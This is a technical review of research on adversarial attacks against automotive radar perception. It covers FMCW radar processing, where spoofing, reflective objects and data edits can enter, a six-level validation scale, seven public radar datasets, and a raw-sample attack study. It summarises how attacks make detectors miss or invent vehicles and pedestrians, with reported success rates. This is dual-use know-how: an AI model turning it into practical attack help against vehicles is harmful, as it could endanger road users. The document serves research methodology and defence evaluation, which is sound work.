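# Datasets, simulators and hardware tests in research on attacks against automotive radar perception

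## How automotive radar produces data and where an attack can enter

Automotive radar sends out radio waves a few millimetres long and analyses the echoes to measure how far away objects are, in what direction they lie, and how fast they approach or recede. Cars use it for functions such as adaptive cruise control, and developers of self-driving cars combine it with cameras and lidar, a laser scanner. *Exploring Radar Data Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, Guan and colleagues, 2023) lists radar's ability to work through fog, rain and snow as a main strength. Its listed drawbacks are that radar has trouble telling apart objects that lie in nearly the same direction, and that a pedestrian may appear as only a few points.

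In newer designs, a neural network turns the radar's output into a list of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Small, deliberate changes to the input can make such networks fail, and the signal processing ahead of the network can register false echoes as real ones. Researchers have used both weaknesses to make radar perception miss objects, misplace them or detect objects that aren't there. Some edited stored radar data, while others aimed a transmitter at a working radar. How far either result applies to a car on the road depends on what happens to the signal between the radar's antenna and the final list of objects.

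### From chirp to distance

The standard automotive design is frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar. It transmits chirps, tones whose frequency rises steadily. *The fundamentals of millimeter wave radar sensors* (Iovescu and Rao, 2020), a white paper from the chip maker Texas Instruments, gives the example of a chirp that climbs from 77 to 81 GHz in 40 microseconds. An echo from an object 30 metres away returns 0.2 microseconds after it was sent. By then the transmitted frequency has risen by 20 MHz. A circuit called a mixer combines the outgoing and incoming signals to produce the beat signal, a tone whose frequency equals this difference. A more distant object gives a higher tone, and several objects give several tones at once.

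An analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) then turns the beat signal into raw samples, also called ADC data. The next step, the range transform, applies a Fourier transform to the samples of each chirp. This splits the signal into its component frequencies and produces a peak for each distance at which something reflected the wave.

Range resolution is the smallest difference in distance at which two objects still produce separate peaks. An observation of duration T can separate two tones only if their frequencies differ by more than 1/T. Combined with the relation between distance and tone frequency, this gives a range resolution of c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the chirp's bandwidth. A 4 GHz sweep gives a resolution of 3.75 centimetres.

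### Speed and angle

An object barely moves between one chirp and the next, but the phase of its echo (the position within the wave's cycle) changes measurably. At 10 metres per second, an object covers 0.4 millimetres in 40 microseconds, which shifts the phase of the echo by a fifth of a cycle if the wavelength is 4 millimetres. The radar therefore sends a frame of many chirps and applies a second Fourier transform across them, the Doppler transform. This produces a range-Doppler map, a grid of echo strength over distance and speed. Radar maps can also use distance and angle as their axes. Speed resolution is λ/(2T), where λ is the wavelength and T is now the duration of the frame. At the same wavelength, a radar with a 10-millisecond frame can separate two objects at the same distance if their speeds differ by at least 0.2 metres per second.

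Phase repeats every cycle, so measurable speed has an upper limit too. With chirps 40 microseconds apart, the radar can measure speed unambiguously only up to 25 metres per second towards or away from it. Above that, the reading wraps round to a wrong value.

The radar finds an echo's direction by comparing the signal at several receivers. An echo arriving from the side reaches one receiver slightly before the next, and the phase difference between them gives the angle. More antennas spread over a greater width give finer angular resolution. Designers can widen the array by adding transmitters, because each pair of a transmitter and a receiver acts as a separate antenna position. Two transmitters and four receivers can therefore form a virtual array of eight. *Raw High-Definition Radar for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) describes this as the common way to improve angular resolution without a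 physically larger antenna.

For N virtual antennas a distance d apart, the angular resolution straight ahead is λ/(Nd), in radians. Eight antennas at the usual spacing of half a wavelength give a resolution of a quarter of a radian, or about 14 degrees. At a range of 50 metres, that angle spans 12.5 metres, more than three traffic lanes.

*Understanding Range and Angular Resolution in mmWave Radar Devices* (Quintanilla, Block and Nafisi, 2025) explains the formula's limits. It holds for stationary, point-like objects at exactly the same distance, processed with an ordinary Fourier transform. Two cars at different distances or speeds appear in different parts of the map, so the radar can tell them apart however close they are in angle. More elaborate processing can typically halve the angle needed to separate two objects. Resolution is also different from accuracy. One Texas Instruments chip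 needs 25 degrees to separate two objects but can place a single object straight ahead to within about one degree. Some research vehicles carry a rotating radar, which gets its angles from where it points, as *RadarSplat* (2025) explains, so the array formula does not apply to it.

### Why small cells do not mean fine resolution

The cells of a radar map, which look like the pixels of a photograph, can be spaced more finely than the radar can resolve, because their spacing depends on how many points the software computes. Software often adds zeros to the samples before the Fourier transform, a step called zero-padding, which produces more, narrower cells. Hinderer, Riese and colleagues (2026) state in *Super-Resolution of Range-Doppler Maps* that this adds no information and does not narrow the peak that a target produces. It can still help software find the exact top of a peak. The instrument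 maker NI similarly explains in its guide *Zero Padding* that the step makes the display finer without improving the underlying frequency resolution.

The radar used to record the data in *CARRADA Dataset* (Ouaknine, Newson and colleagues, 2020), for example, has eight virtual antennas, which at half-wavelength spacing can separate objects about 14 degrees apart. Its angle cells are only 0.70 degrees wide, because the map divides 180 degrees into 256 cells. An attack that alters a single angle cell of such a map therefore makes a change about twenty times narrower than the mark a real echo would leave. The distance cells are 20 centimetres deep, which is coarser than the 3.75 centimetres that the listed 4 GHz sweep would allow.

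### From map to objects

Most cells of a map hold only noise and clutter (unwanted echoes from the ground, walls and street signs). This background varies from place to place, so radars use constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, which adapts the detection threshold to local noise. A fixed threshold would miss targets or raise too many false alarms. The simplest form of CFAR averages the power of N cells around the tested cell, leaving out the closest, and multiplies that average by a constant α. If the tested cell's power exceeds the product, it counts as a detection. Hinderer and colleagues give the constant as α = N(P^(−1/N) − 1), where P is the false-alarm probability that the designer accepts. For 16 neighbouring cells and a false-alarm probability of one in ten thousand, a cell needs about 12.5 times the average power of those neighbours to count as a detection.

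This calculation assumes that the neighbouring cells contain no targets and share the same random noise. Hinderer and colleagues acknowledge that their indoor and outdoor scenes violate this assumption. A second object in the neighbouring cells raises the average and therefore the threshold, so the radar can miss a real target, as Yao and colleagues note.

The surviving cells become the radar point cloud, a sparse list of detections, each with a position and usually a speed. The order of the steps differs between systems. *Tesla-Rapture* (2021), a paper on gesture recognition, describes a Texas Instruments evaluation kit that applies CFAR first and then estimates angles only for peaks above the CFAR threshold.

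Tracking software then matches new detections to objects from earlier frames and smooths the result with a filter, which supplies the positions and velocities of surrounding objects. *Radar Interference Mitigation for Automated Driving* (2019) places tracking at the end of the FMCW chain. Tracking may well remove a false point that lasts for one frame.

Learned detectors take their input from different stages of the processing chain. *TileMask* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that takes several successive range-angle maps and proposes candidate objects, each with a confidence score for every class. The software then drops low-scoring candidates and merges the rest. Other networks take point clouds, and a few take raw samples. Preprocessing includes every step between the raw samples and the network's input, such as Fourier transforms, scaling and thresholding.

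Which input matters in practice depends partly on what data the radar outputs. *Revisiting Radar Perception With Spectral Point Clouds* (Alsharif, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most high-resolution automotive radars export only processed points, after proprietary filtering. Its experiments also showed that a point-cloud detector can match one that reads full range-Doppler maps. An attack on these maps may therefore not apply to a car whose radar doesn't output them.

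### Five places to interfere

Researchers can insert an attack into the scene, the radio signals in the air, the raw samples, or the map or point cloud computed from those samples. An attack is physical if it changes the scene or the signals in front of a real radar, and digital if it changes only stored or simulated data.

An attacker can change the scene by placing or reshaping objects. Zhu and colleagues attached small objects covered in angled metal tiles to a vehicle, which changed the vehicle's echoes so that the detector failed to report it. This attack requires access to the vehicle, but no transmitter or timing, because the objects reflect the radar's own signal. The attacker has less control, however, because the objects' shape is fixed in advance and must remain effective as the approaching car's distance and viewing angle change.

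Attacks through the air use a transmitter. In spoofing, it sends or returns signals that the radar registers as echoes of real objects. The attacker does not need access to the target's bodywork, but timing is a severe problem because an error of one nanosecond in delay moves a false object by 15 centimetres. Zhu and colleagues describe earlier spoofing attacks as requiring either special equipment at a specific distance or synchronisation to less than a nanosecond. They also report that these attacks altered the output of the Fourier transforms but did not effectively fool the neural network that processes it.

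Researchers who edit raw samples add their perturbation directly to the recorded data, without transmitting a signal. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018), which concerns communications rather than radar, lists three assumptions behind its basic attack: the attacker knows the exact input, is synchronised with the transmitter and knows the network. Synchronisation can decide the result. In *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems*, Guesmi and Alouani (2022) attacked a network that classifies obstacles from radar signals. When the added noise was perfectly aligned, standard methods made the network mislabel 98% of the perturbed signals. With random time shifts, that share fell sharply, and small perturbations stopped working. Guesmi and Alouani then designed noise that tolerates shifts. Their radar sends short pulses instead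 of chirps, so these results cannot be applied directly to FMCW radar, but an attacker targeting FMCW radar also has to deal with changing timing.

Editing samples in a file also implicitly assumes that an attacker can perturb each antenna's samples differently. A single distant transmitter cannot do this, because its signal reaches all the antennas in nearly the same form, with phase steps set by its direction.

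Editing the map is less physically realistic, since it treats every cell as independently adjustable. *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (2021) did this with networks that recognise human activities from radar, generating 1,000 altered examples and measuring how small the alterations could be. Real echoes spread over neighbouring cells in a characteristic pattern. A zero-padded map has more cells than independent samples, so many combinations of cell values correspond to no received signal. A map-level attack therefore shows that the network is fragile, but not whether any transmitter could produce the altered map.

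Finally, a study can edit the point cloud. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) shifted the distances of recorded points, removed up to 70% of them, or added up to 50% more. Such edits require an attacker who can control the radar's output after all its thresholds have been applied. The study excludes attacks on communication links and on the fusion software, which leaves open how an attacker would make these changes.

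### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and all its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, which show the direction in which to slightly change each input number to increase the network's error. A black-box attacker has neither parameters nor gradients. Some black-box attackers build a substitute network, design an attack against it, and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the target network. Zhou and colleagues instead applied generic corruptions of increasing strength.

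The labels "white-box" and "black-box" are less informative for radar than they sound, because they describe only what the attacker knows about the network. Guesmi and Alouani assume an attacker who knows every network parameter but cannot tell when the radar transmits. Zhou and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who knows nothing about the network but can rewrite the point cloud at will, and who is far more powerful in most respects. A useful description of a radar attacker also covers the chirp settings, the timing and the preprocessing.

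### Six levels of validation

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on the perception of autonomous vehicles, record whether each study used simulation, a dataset or real-world tests. For radar the real-world category needs splitting, since it can cover anything from a laboratory circuit to a moving car. Six validation levels capture how close a test came to a deployed vehicle:

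1. Edited recordings. The researcher alters stored samples, maps or points and runs the software again. The background data are real, but the attack need not correspond to any possible signal.
2. Simulated signals. A program computes the echoes and the attacker's signal from a model of the scene and the radar. The attack now has to obey physics, to the extent that the model includes it.
3. A bench test by cable or at a substitute frequency. Real electronics face real timing errors and noise. The cable removes antennas and open-air propagation from the test, while a substitute frequency leaves out the behaviour of hardware in the band that car radars use.
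4. Over the air against a development board, an evaluation kit with an automotive radar chip. The signal travels through space to real antennas, and the researcher can choose the settings and read the raw samples.
5. Over the air against a production radar, a finished unit as fitted to cars on sale. Its firmware is closed, and it usually outputs only detections or tracked objects.
6. The response of a whole vehicle. The test measures whether the car brakes, steers or issues a warning, after tracking and any other sensors have had their effect.

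Khan and colleagues describe driving software as a chain of perception, planning and control in which each part relies on the one before, so a perception error can cause sudden braking or a collision. The error can also have no effect if the tracker discards the false object or the camera data outweighs it. Determining which happens requires a test at level 6.

A higher level is closer to deployment but is not necessarily better science. A careful level 1 study can cover thousands of frames, change one factor at a time and give other researchers everything they need to repeat it. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, attacked only one sensor at a time to trace how each disturbance spreads. A level 6 demonstration may consist of a few runs with one car on one afternoon, and closed firmware can make it impossible to tell why the attack worked. Edited recordings may be the best evidence available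 on whether a network relies too heavily on a particular feature of its input, but they are poor evidence that a roadside device could stop a car.

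## What the public radar datasets record

An attack on recorded data can only change what the recording contains, so researchers cannot use sparse points to test interference with raw samples, or maps without a speed axis to test false speeds. Seven public datasets range from raw samples to processed points and also differ in hardware, labels and setting.

### Who recorded what

*RADIATE* (Sheeny, De Pellegrin and colleagues, 2020) contains five hours of images from a Navtech CTS350-X, a radar scanner with a rotating antenna. The team drove in and around Edinburgh between February 2019 and February 2020, in sun, rain, fog and snow and at night, and labelled three of the five hours. Each image covers the full 360 degrees around the vehicle and has distance and angle as its axes. The scanner provides no Doppler information, so RADIATE contains no speed measurements. The labelled hours hold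 44,140 images, or about four a second. *Automotive RADAR sub-sampling via object detection networks* (Sakthi, Tewfik and colleagues, 2023) gives a matching rate of 4 Hz for recordings made in Oxford with another Navtech scanner.

Ouaknine and colleagues recorded CARRADA on a test track in Canada, which they chose to reduce environmental noise. The radar and a camera sat on a stationary car while one or two pedestrians, cyclists or cars moved in front of it. The 30 sequences total 21 minutes. Each frame is a three-dimensional array, or tensor, whose size *ERASE-Net* (2022) gives as 256 distance cells by 256 angle cells by 64 speed cells. The release also includes two-dimensional maps of distance against angle and of distance against speed.

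For *nuScenes* (2019), Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues fitted two small electric cars each with five radars, six cameras and a lidar, and drove them through dense traffic in Boston and Singapore. They picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from 15 hours of driving, favouring busy junctions, rare vehicles and risky manoeuvres. Ouaknine (2022) identifies the radars as ARS 408-21 units in the doctoral thesis *Deep learning for radar data exploitation of autonomous vehicle*. The dataset contains only the radars' processed points, with at most 40 on an object 10 metres away and at most 10 on an object 50 metres away.

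*Rethinking of Radar's Role* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced CRUW, a dataset of 396,000 frames at 30 per second. Its 464 sequences come from parking lots, campus roads, city streets and a highway, but only 12 are from the highway. The radar's field of view ends at 25 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 1.8 seconds.

RADIal, the dataset released with *Raw High-Definition Radar for Multi-Task Learning*, provides raw samples from a radar with 192 virtual antennas. *RAVEN* (2026) reports that RADIal has 91 sequences and about 9,550 labelled vehicles in 8,252 labelled frames, or little more than one vehicle per frame. RADIal is no longer the only large-scale dataset with raw samples, although *RAVEN* describes it that way. Roldan, Palffy and colleagues (2024) released raw samples from a large antenna array on a car in Delft with *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft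 Dataset*, which also lists an earlier collection of 189,000 raw frames from an eight-antenna radar.

*K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022) records the vertical angle as a fourth axis. Most of its bad-weather frames come from Gangwon-do, the South Korean province with the most snow, and most of its city frames come from Daejeon.

In the table, rates marked "about" are frame counts divided by recording time. K-Radar has a dash because Roldan and colleagues list no recording time for it in their dataset comparison.

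| Dataset | Radar and antennas | Frames per second | Reach | Radar data released | Size | Labels | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIATE | Navtech CTS350-X, rotating antenna | about 4 | 100 m | Range-angle images, no Doppler | 44,140 labelled images | Boxes drawn by people on radar images, with camera as a check | Edinburgh area |
| CARRADA | 77 GHz, 2 transmitters, 4 receivers | about 10 | 50 m | Range-angle-Doppler tensors and flat maps | 12,666 frames, 7,193 labelled | Semi-automatic, from camera | Test track in Canada |
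| nuScenes | Five 77 GHz radars | 13, labelled at 2 | 250 m | Processed points | 1.3 million point clouds, 40,000 labelled moments | 3D boxes by expert annotators | Boston, Singapore |
| CRUW | 77 GHz, 2 transmitters, 4 receivers | 30 | 25 m | Range-angle images with amplitude and phase | 396,000 frames | Automatic points from camera and radar, partly corrected by hand | Parking lots, campus, streets, highway |
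| RADIal | 12 transmitters, 16 receivers | about 3.5 | 103 m | Raw samples, range-Doppler data | 25,000 frames, 8,252 labelled | Models on camera and lidar, checked by people | City, countryside, highway |
| K-Radar | 4D radar in the front grille | – | Labels to 120 m | 4D power tensors, point clouds | 35,000 frames, 93,300 boxes | 3D boxes drawn on lidar data | Gangwon-do, Daejeon |
| RaDelft | Texas Instruments board, 12 transmitters, 16 receivers | 10 | Reference data to 50 m | Raw samples, power cubes, point clouds | 16,975 frames | Lidar points as reference | Delft |

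### Contrasts that matter for attacks

The datasets' angular resolution varies by a factor of about ten. At 25 metres, RaDelft's resolution of 1.33 degrees corresponds to 0.6 metres, RADIATE's 1.8 degrees to 0.8 metres, and CRUW's 15 degrees to 6.5 metres, or roughly two traffic lanes. An attack that moves an object one lane sideways is therefore a large change in RADIATE but too small for CRUW's radar to resolve.

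RADIATE gets its sharp images from a rotating scanner that differs from the radar in ordinary cars. Sheeny and colleagues note that current automotive radars usually measure direction with several transmitters and receivers. A rotating scanner has no such array, so an attacker has no phase pattern across antennas to imitate. The scanner's beam is 1.8 degrees wide and turns four times a second, so it points at any one spot for only about 1.25 milliseconds per turn. RADIATE also lacks Doppler data, so software can estimate an object's speed only by comparing images taken a quarter of a second apart. A car approaching at 20 metres per second covers 5 metres in that time.

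The radar that recorded CARRADA never moved, so walls, signs and the ground stay at zero on the dataset's speed axis, and anything that moves towards or away from the radar stands apart from them. On a moving car, stationary objects appear to approach at a speed that depends on their direction, so this background spreads over many speed cells. A false moving object is therefore probably easier to separate from the background in CARRADA than it would be in traffic. The speed axis also ends at 13.43 metres per second, about 48 km/h, which excludes most of what a radar would detect on a motorway.

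### CARRADA's bandwidth does not match its range resolution

Ouaknine and colleagues list a sweep bandwidth of 4 GHz and a range resolution of 0.20 metres. But a 4 GHz sweep would allow a resolution of 0.0375 metres, and a resolution of 0.20 metres requires only 750 MHz.

Their other figures support the stated range resolution of 0.20 metres. With 256 samples per chirp, the range transform can produce at most 256 independent distance cells. If those samples covered the full 4 GHz, each cell would be 3.75 centimetres deep and the map would end at 9.6 metres. But the listed maximum range is 50 metres, and one of the published example scenes shows a car about 33 metres away. Dividing 50 metres by 256 gives 19.5 centimetres, which rounds to 0.20 metres.

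The most likely explanation is that 4 GHz describes the full sweep or the band available to the radar, and that the converter digitised only about 750 MHz of it. A radar does not have to sample the whole chirp. In RaDelft, the frequency rises by 35 MHz per microsecond for 28 microseconds, a sweep of 980 MHz, but Roldan and colleagues give an effective bandwidth of 750 MHz and a range resolution of 0.2 metres. CARRADA's parameter list omits the chirp slope and the sampling rate, either of which would settle the question. *ERASE-Net* repeats the two inconsistent figures alongside consistent ones for an NXP radar.

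The error affects anyone who adds synthetic echoes to CARRADA, because a simulator set to 4 GHz would produce peaks about five times too narrow. A network might then react to the narrow peaks instead of to the false object. The listed speed figures are consistent, since 64 cells of 0.42 metres per second cover the range from −13.43 to +13.43. Cells on the distance and speed axes thus roughly match the radar's resolution, unlike the zero-padded angle cells.

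### What each format can express

Raw samples give researchers the widest choice, because they can add interference or a false echo with a chosen distance, speed and direction, and then rerun any processing chain on the result. Editing the samples doesn't reproduce effects that occur before digitisation, such as a nearby transmitter overloading the receiver's amplifier. Giving a false echo a direction also requires knowing the antenna positions. RaDelft's board has a public layout, but Roldan and colleagues point out that RADIal's layout is not public, which rules out advanced array processing. RADIal's software can still turn samples into angle maps, as *ADCNet* (2023) describes, so a researcher could check a false echo's apparent direction in those maps.

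A complex tensor, in which each cell holds an amplitude and a phase, is nearly as flexible as raw samples. The processing up to this stage consists largely of Fourier transforms, which are linear, so the transform of a scene plus an attack equals the transform of the scene plus the transform of the attack. But when the tensor is zero-padded, most edits to it match no possible signal. A CARRADA frame starts as 256 samples from each of 64 chirps at eight virtual antennas, or 131,072 values, while its zero-padded tensor has about 4.2 million cells, 32 times as many.

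CARRADA's stored tensors may not retain phase, which is worth checking before use. Ouaknine defines the tensor as complex but gives its size as 17 megabytes, or four bytes per cell, while a single-precision complex number takes eight bytes. The files may therefore hold only magnitudes, or complex numbers at reduced precision.

CRUW's images keep amplitude and phase but have no speed axis. Wang and colleagues describe speed as implicit in this format. A network can recover it by comparing the images from several chirps of the same frame. Attacks on speed are therefore possible only where the data include more than one chirp.

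RADIATE's images can represent an object that is missing, invented or displaced in the horizontal plane, but not one with the wrong speed. Researchers also cannot use them to test the common-sense defence of checking whether an object's measured speed agrees with its movement between frames.

CARRADA's flat distance-angle and distance-speed maps show the same scene, so a real object appears at the same distance in both. An attack on only one map breaks that agreement. Some networks learn from this agreement. For example, *Learning Structurally Consistent Representations for Multi-View Radar Semantic Segmentation* (Zia, Ramzan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to give consistent answers along the shared distance axis. Results from editing a single map provide little evidence about such a network.

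Researchers can add, delete or move detections in a point cloud and change their speeds, but the point cloud omits everything that fell below the detection threshold. Ouaknine warns that CFAR thresholding shrinks the outlines of objects and loses weak echoes, especially from non-metallic objects such as pedestrians. Paek and colleagues compare the best nuScenes results of the time, which were 69.7% average precision with lidar and 4.9% with radar points alone. Only part of that gap is due to CFAR, because the two sensors also differ in other ways.

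How much the discarded data matter depends on how the network was trained. Alsharif and colleagues found that a point-cloud detector could match one that reads full range-Doppler maps. *Rethinking Radar 3D Perception* (2026) similarly reports that fuller radar data did not reliably help when the network was trained only on labelled objects. But when the network was first trained to reconstruct hidden parts of unlabelled radar spectra, it detected objects better from full spectra than from points, on both K-Radar and RADIal. The weak echoes therefore carry usable information, and a network that relies on them may have weaknesses that tests on point clouds cannot reveal.

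### What happens to phase

Ouaknine gives the formula that turns a CARRADA tensor X into a map of distance r and angle a:

x(r, a) = 10 log₁₀ [ (1/D) Σ |X(r, a, d)|² ]

The sum runs over the D speed cells d. Squaring the magnitude removes the phase, so the complex values 5, −5 and 3 + 4i all become 25. Averaging then removes the distribution of power over speed. The logarithm that follows loses nothing, since raising 10 to the power x/10 recovers the averaged power exactly.

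On a logarithmic scale, the amount of power an edit adds depends on the cell's original power. Adding 3 decibels doubles a cell's power, whatever it was before. If a truck's cell is 40 decibels stronger than a noise cell, the same 3-decibel edit adds 10,000 times as much power to the truck's cell. An attack with the same decibel limit on every cell can therefore add far more power to strong cells than to weak ones.

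Missing phase also prevents an accurate calculation of what an attacker's signal would do. Two radio signals add as amplitudes, and the result depends on the phase difference φ between them:

|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2|a||b| cos φ

If the attacker's signal b has half the amplitude of the existing echo a, the cell's power can be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 times its original value (6 decibels weaker to 3.5 decibels stronger), depending on the phase difference φ between the two signals. Power maps, such as K-Radar's tensor or CARRADA's two-dimensional maps, do not contain φ, so researchers have to guess it. The guess hardly matters for a strong false echo in an almost empty cell. If b has ten times the amplitude of a, the uncertainty is less than 1 decibel either way. Power maps are therefore adequate for studying strong false echoes but poor for studying attacks that weaken or cancel a real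 echo.

Some pipelines take the maximum along an axis instead of the average. Complex numbers have no natural order, so the software compares magnitudes, and the phase is lost unless the software also copies the complex value of the largest cell. RaDelft's processed cubes take the maximum over elevation, storing only the highest power and its elevation for each combination of distance, speed and horizontal angle. Taking a maximum also hides some attacks completely. If three cells have powers of 9, 4 and 1, raising the second to 8 leaves the maximum at 9, whereas the average rises from 4.7 to 6. RaDelft users can recover the lost information from the raw samples, which are also in the release.

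### Why a point cloud does not determine one signal

Suppose a researcher adds one point to a recorded point cloud and the detector reports a car that isn't there. To repeat this on a road, an attacker would need a signal that produces the same point. Many different signals would, and nothing in the edited file favors one over another.

In the CFAR example from the previous section, a cell produces a point only if its power exceeds 12.5 times the average power of its 16 neighbours. A cell with power 10 whose neighbours average 1 therefore produces no point. It would produce one if its power rose to 13, or if the neighbours' average fell to 0.75, which would lower the threshold to 9.4. A transmitter can cause the first change by adding energy, but the second requires removing energy from several cells, which is far harder. Both changes add the same point to the point cloud, apart from its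 recorded strength.

Deleting a point is just as ambiguous, because different attacks could correspond to the same edited file. Suppose the detection threshold is 12.5 times the average power of the neighbouring cells. A cell with power 15 among neighbours that average 1 is then a detection. An attacker with access to the vehicle could change its shape or surface so that the echo falls below 12.5. An attacker with a radio could instead transmit noise that raises the neighbours' average to 1.3, and so the threshold to about 16, without weakening the echo.

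A point cloud gives almost no information about the signal below the detection threshold. A distance-speed map with CARRADA's dimensions has 16,384 cells. If 50 of them produce points, the point cloud shows only that each of the other 16,334 stayed under its local threshold. It does not give the phase for any cell, including the 50. *4DR P2T* (2025) describes an attempt to reconstruct a full four-axis tensor from radar points using a trained generative model. The output is one plausible tensor among many that fit the points, and it still contains only power values, without phase.

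Some edited point clouds could not have come from any radar signal. For example, a radar with 20-centimetre distance cells would not normally report two points 5 centimetres apart in the same direction and at the same speed. Moving one point can also require changing its neighbours, because the signal energy that produced it contributes to their detection thresholds. Researchers also cannot run a commercial radar's proprietary filtering on a candidate signal to see which points it would produce.

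### Label errors

People find radar data hard to read, so most of these datasets take their labels at least partly from other sensors. In CARRADA, an image-recognition network first finds objects in the video. The software estimates each object's position from the point where it touches the ground and its speed from its movement over one second. It then attaches the object to the nearest cluster of radar points, follows that cluster through the sequence and projects it back onto the maps. Ouaknine and colleagues report that this goes wrong when one object hides another, because the hidden object's cluster disappears, and when two objects are close together and move at similar speeds, because their clusters are difficult to separate.

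The labels are also less precise in angle than in speed, because the radar's angular resolution is low. The dataset's baseline networks do much worse on distance-angle maps than on distance-speed maps. The best network's overlap with the labelled area drops from 51% to 25% for cars and from 16% to zero for cyclists. An attack meant to hide cyclists from that network in the distance-angle maps would have no effect, because the network already fails to detect them.

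CRUW's labels come from an automatic method that aligns objects in the camera image with peaks in the radar image. For evaluation, people corrected 10% of the ordinary data and all of the sequences with poor image quality. In RADIATE, people drew the boxes on the radar images after looking at the camera images. Rain, fog and snow sometimes blur or block the camera, which makes that check less reliable. The nuScenes labels cover any object with at least one lidar or radar point, so a labelled object may have no radar points.

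RaDelft has no object boxes and uses lidar points as its reference. Roldan and colleagues acknowledge that a misalignment of a few centimetres between the sensors drastically lowers the measured detection rate, even if the radar has found the object.

These errors can inflate an attack's reported success. A study that counts every labelled object the network misses after the attack will include objects the network would have missed anyway. In RADIATE's snow scenes, the baseline detectors score between 5% and 13% average precision, compared with about 79% in the scenes recorded from a parked car. A fair count includes only objects that the detector found in the unaltered recording.

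### Few scenes and shared frames

Frame counts overstate how much independent material a dataset contains. CARRADA's 12,666 frames show 78 individual appearances of people, cyclists and cars, all at one site. Wang and colleagues considered it too simple for practical use, but they were presenting a competing dataset. RADIATE includes 34 minutes of snow, but only 3 are labelled. At CRUW's 30 frames per second, a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 33 centimetres between frames, less than 1.5 times the range resolution.

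A random split can put near-duplicate neighbouring frames in both the training and the test set. *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra* (2021) warns that this can lead to wrong conclusions about how well a network performs on new data. In its experiments, a classifier did well on new recordings from its training environment but less well in a second environment. Splitting each recording by time is not enough either. *Rad-R* (2026), a dataset of raw samples for diagnosing radar hardware faults, offers a split that trains on the first 80% of each recording and tests on the rest. It treats the resulting score as an upper bound, because scene, sensor and settings are the same in both parts.

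The seven datasets differ in how they separate training data from test data. Wang and colleagues held out complete sequences recorded at other places and times. Roldan and colleagues held out two of their seven scenes, but these are from the same city as the rest. Paek and colleagues divided K-Radar so that every weather and road condition appears in both sets, which does not by itself prevent the same places from appearing in both.

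When training and test frames come from the same sequence, the network may have memorised the scene, which makes its normal performance look better than it is. An attack pattern may also seem to work on new frames when those frames are almost copies of the ones used to compute it. Testing on whole sequences from other places addresses both problems.

### What recordings do well

Recordings contain clutter that a simulator would have to model. RADIATE's city-centre images include reflections from trees, fences, bins and buildings, as well as echoes that reached the scanner by more than one path. Snow built up on K-Radar's sensors during the drives. An attack that works in these conditions has passed a test that a clean simulated scene would not provide.

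Public radar datasets make experiments repeatable. A researcher can run the same frame with and without an attack, so any difference in the output must come from the attack. In road tests, traffic, temperature and the car's position change between runs. If a dataset includes raw samples, the researcher can also keep the attack constant and change the window function or the detection threshold, which shows how much of the effect depends on preprocessing.

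Researchers can compare networks directly by testing them on the same data. Zia and colleagues reported improvements of 1.7 percentage points on CARRADA and 2.3 on RADIal over earlier networks tested on the same benchmarks. Sheeny and colleagues trained one detector on good-weather data only and another on mixed-weather data, then tested both on the same images. The two scored almost equally, at 45.8% and 46.6%, although the mixed-weather training set was less than half as large.

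Comparisons between detectors depend on how much training data is available. When Caesar and colleagues trained several lidar and camera detectors on different amounts of nuScenes data, the ranking changed. Two methods that performed about equally with a small training set differed clearly with a larger one. A ranking of radar networks by their resistance to attack could change in the same way, particularly if it uses a dataset as small as CARRADA.

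## Attacks computed on recorded data

No published attack study appears to use CARRADA or RADIATE, although both would suit the purpose. Researchers still use CARRADA for ordinary perception work, so there are networks to attack. Zia and colleagues made it their primary benchmark in 2026 for labelling the cells of radar maps, and *FreqPKC* (2026), which addresses the same task, reports results on it and on a version with refined distance-angle labels.

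Eight of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed target radar, alone or with other sensors. The review lists no dataset for five of them, the lidar dataset SemanticKITTI for two, and a custom radar dataset for one. Khan and colleagues describe radar-specific perturbations as underexplored. Most of the studies below used other recordings, several of them the researchers' own, and only one used a dataset from the previous section.

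### Raw samples

Guesmi and Alouani recorded their data on a university campus over three months. Their ultra-wideband radar sends short pulses at 3 to 4 GHz and reaches 6 to 10 metres. Each recording has 660 samples. They trained a small network on 800 recordings to tell cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams apart. It labelled 292 of 294 test recordings correctly (99.3%).

The basic attack is white-box and uses gradients to alter the samples in repeated small steps, keeping each change below a limit ε. At ε = 0.002, the network mislabelled 87% of the altered signals. Shifting the added noise by a random time relative to the signal reduced this to 1%. Attack success is defined as one minus accuracy, so it includes the 0.7% of signals that the network mislabels without any attack, and the shifted noise therefore had almost no effect. At the listed sampling rate of 7.69 GHz, a whole recording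 lasts 86 nanoseconds and one sample 0.13 nanoseconds.

Guesmi and Alouani then removed the attack's unrealistic requirements one at a time. They began with universal noise, a single pattern that works on new signals without further computation. With perfect timing and a much higher limit of ε = 0.05, it succeeded 92% of the time, but random timing shifts reduced its effect by more than a third. Computing the pattern over many random shifts recovered much of the loss. A filter that passed only the frequencies carrying 95% of the echoes' power also weakened this new pattern. When they confined the noise to those frequencies, success reached 84% at the same limit.

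These figures come from adding noise to stored signals in software. Guesmi and Alouani write that the attack also worked at several distances, as long as they strengthened the noise to offset the longer path, and that it failed without a clear line of sight. They give no set-up or measurements for those tests, so their evidence belongs at level 1 of the validation scale.

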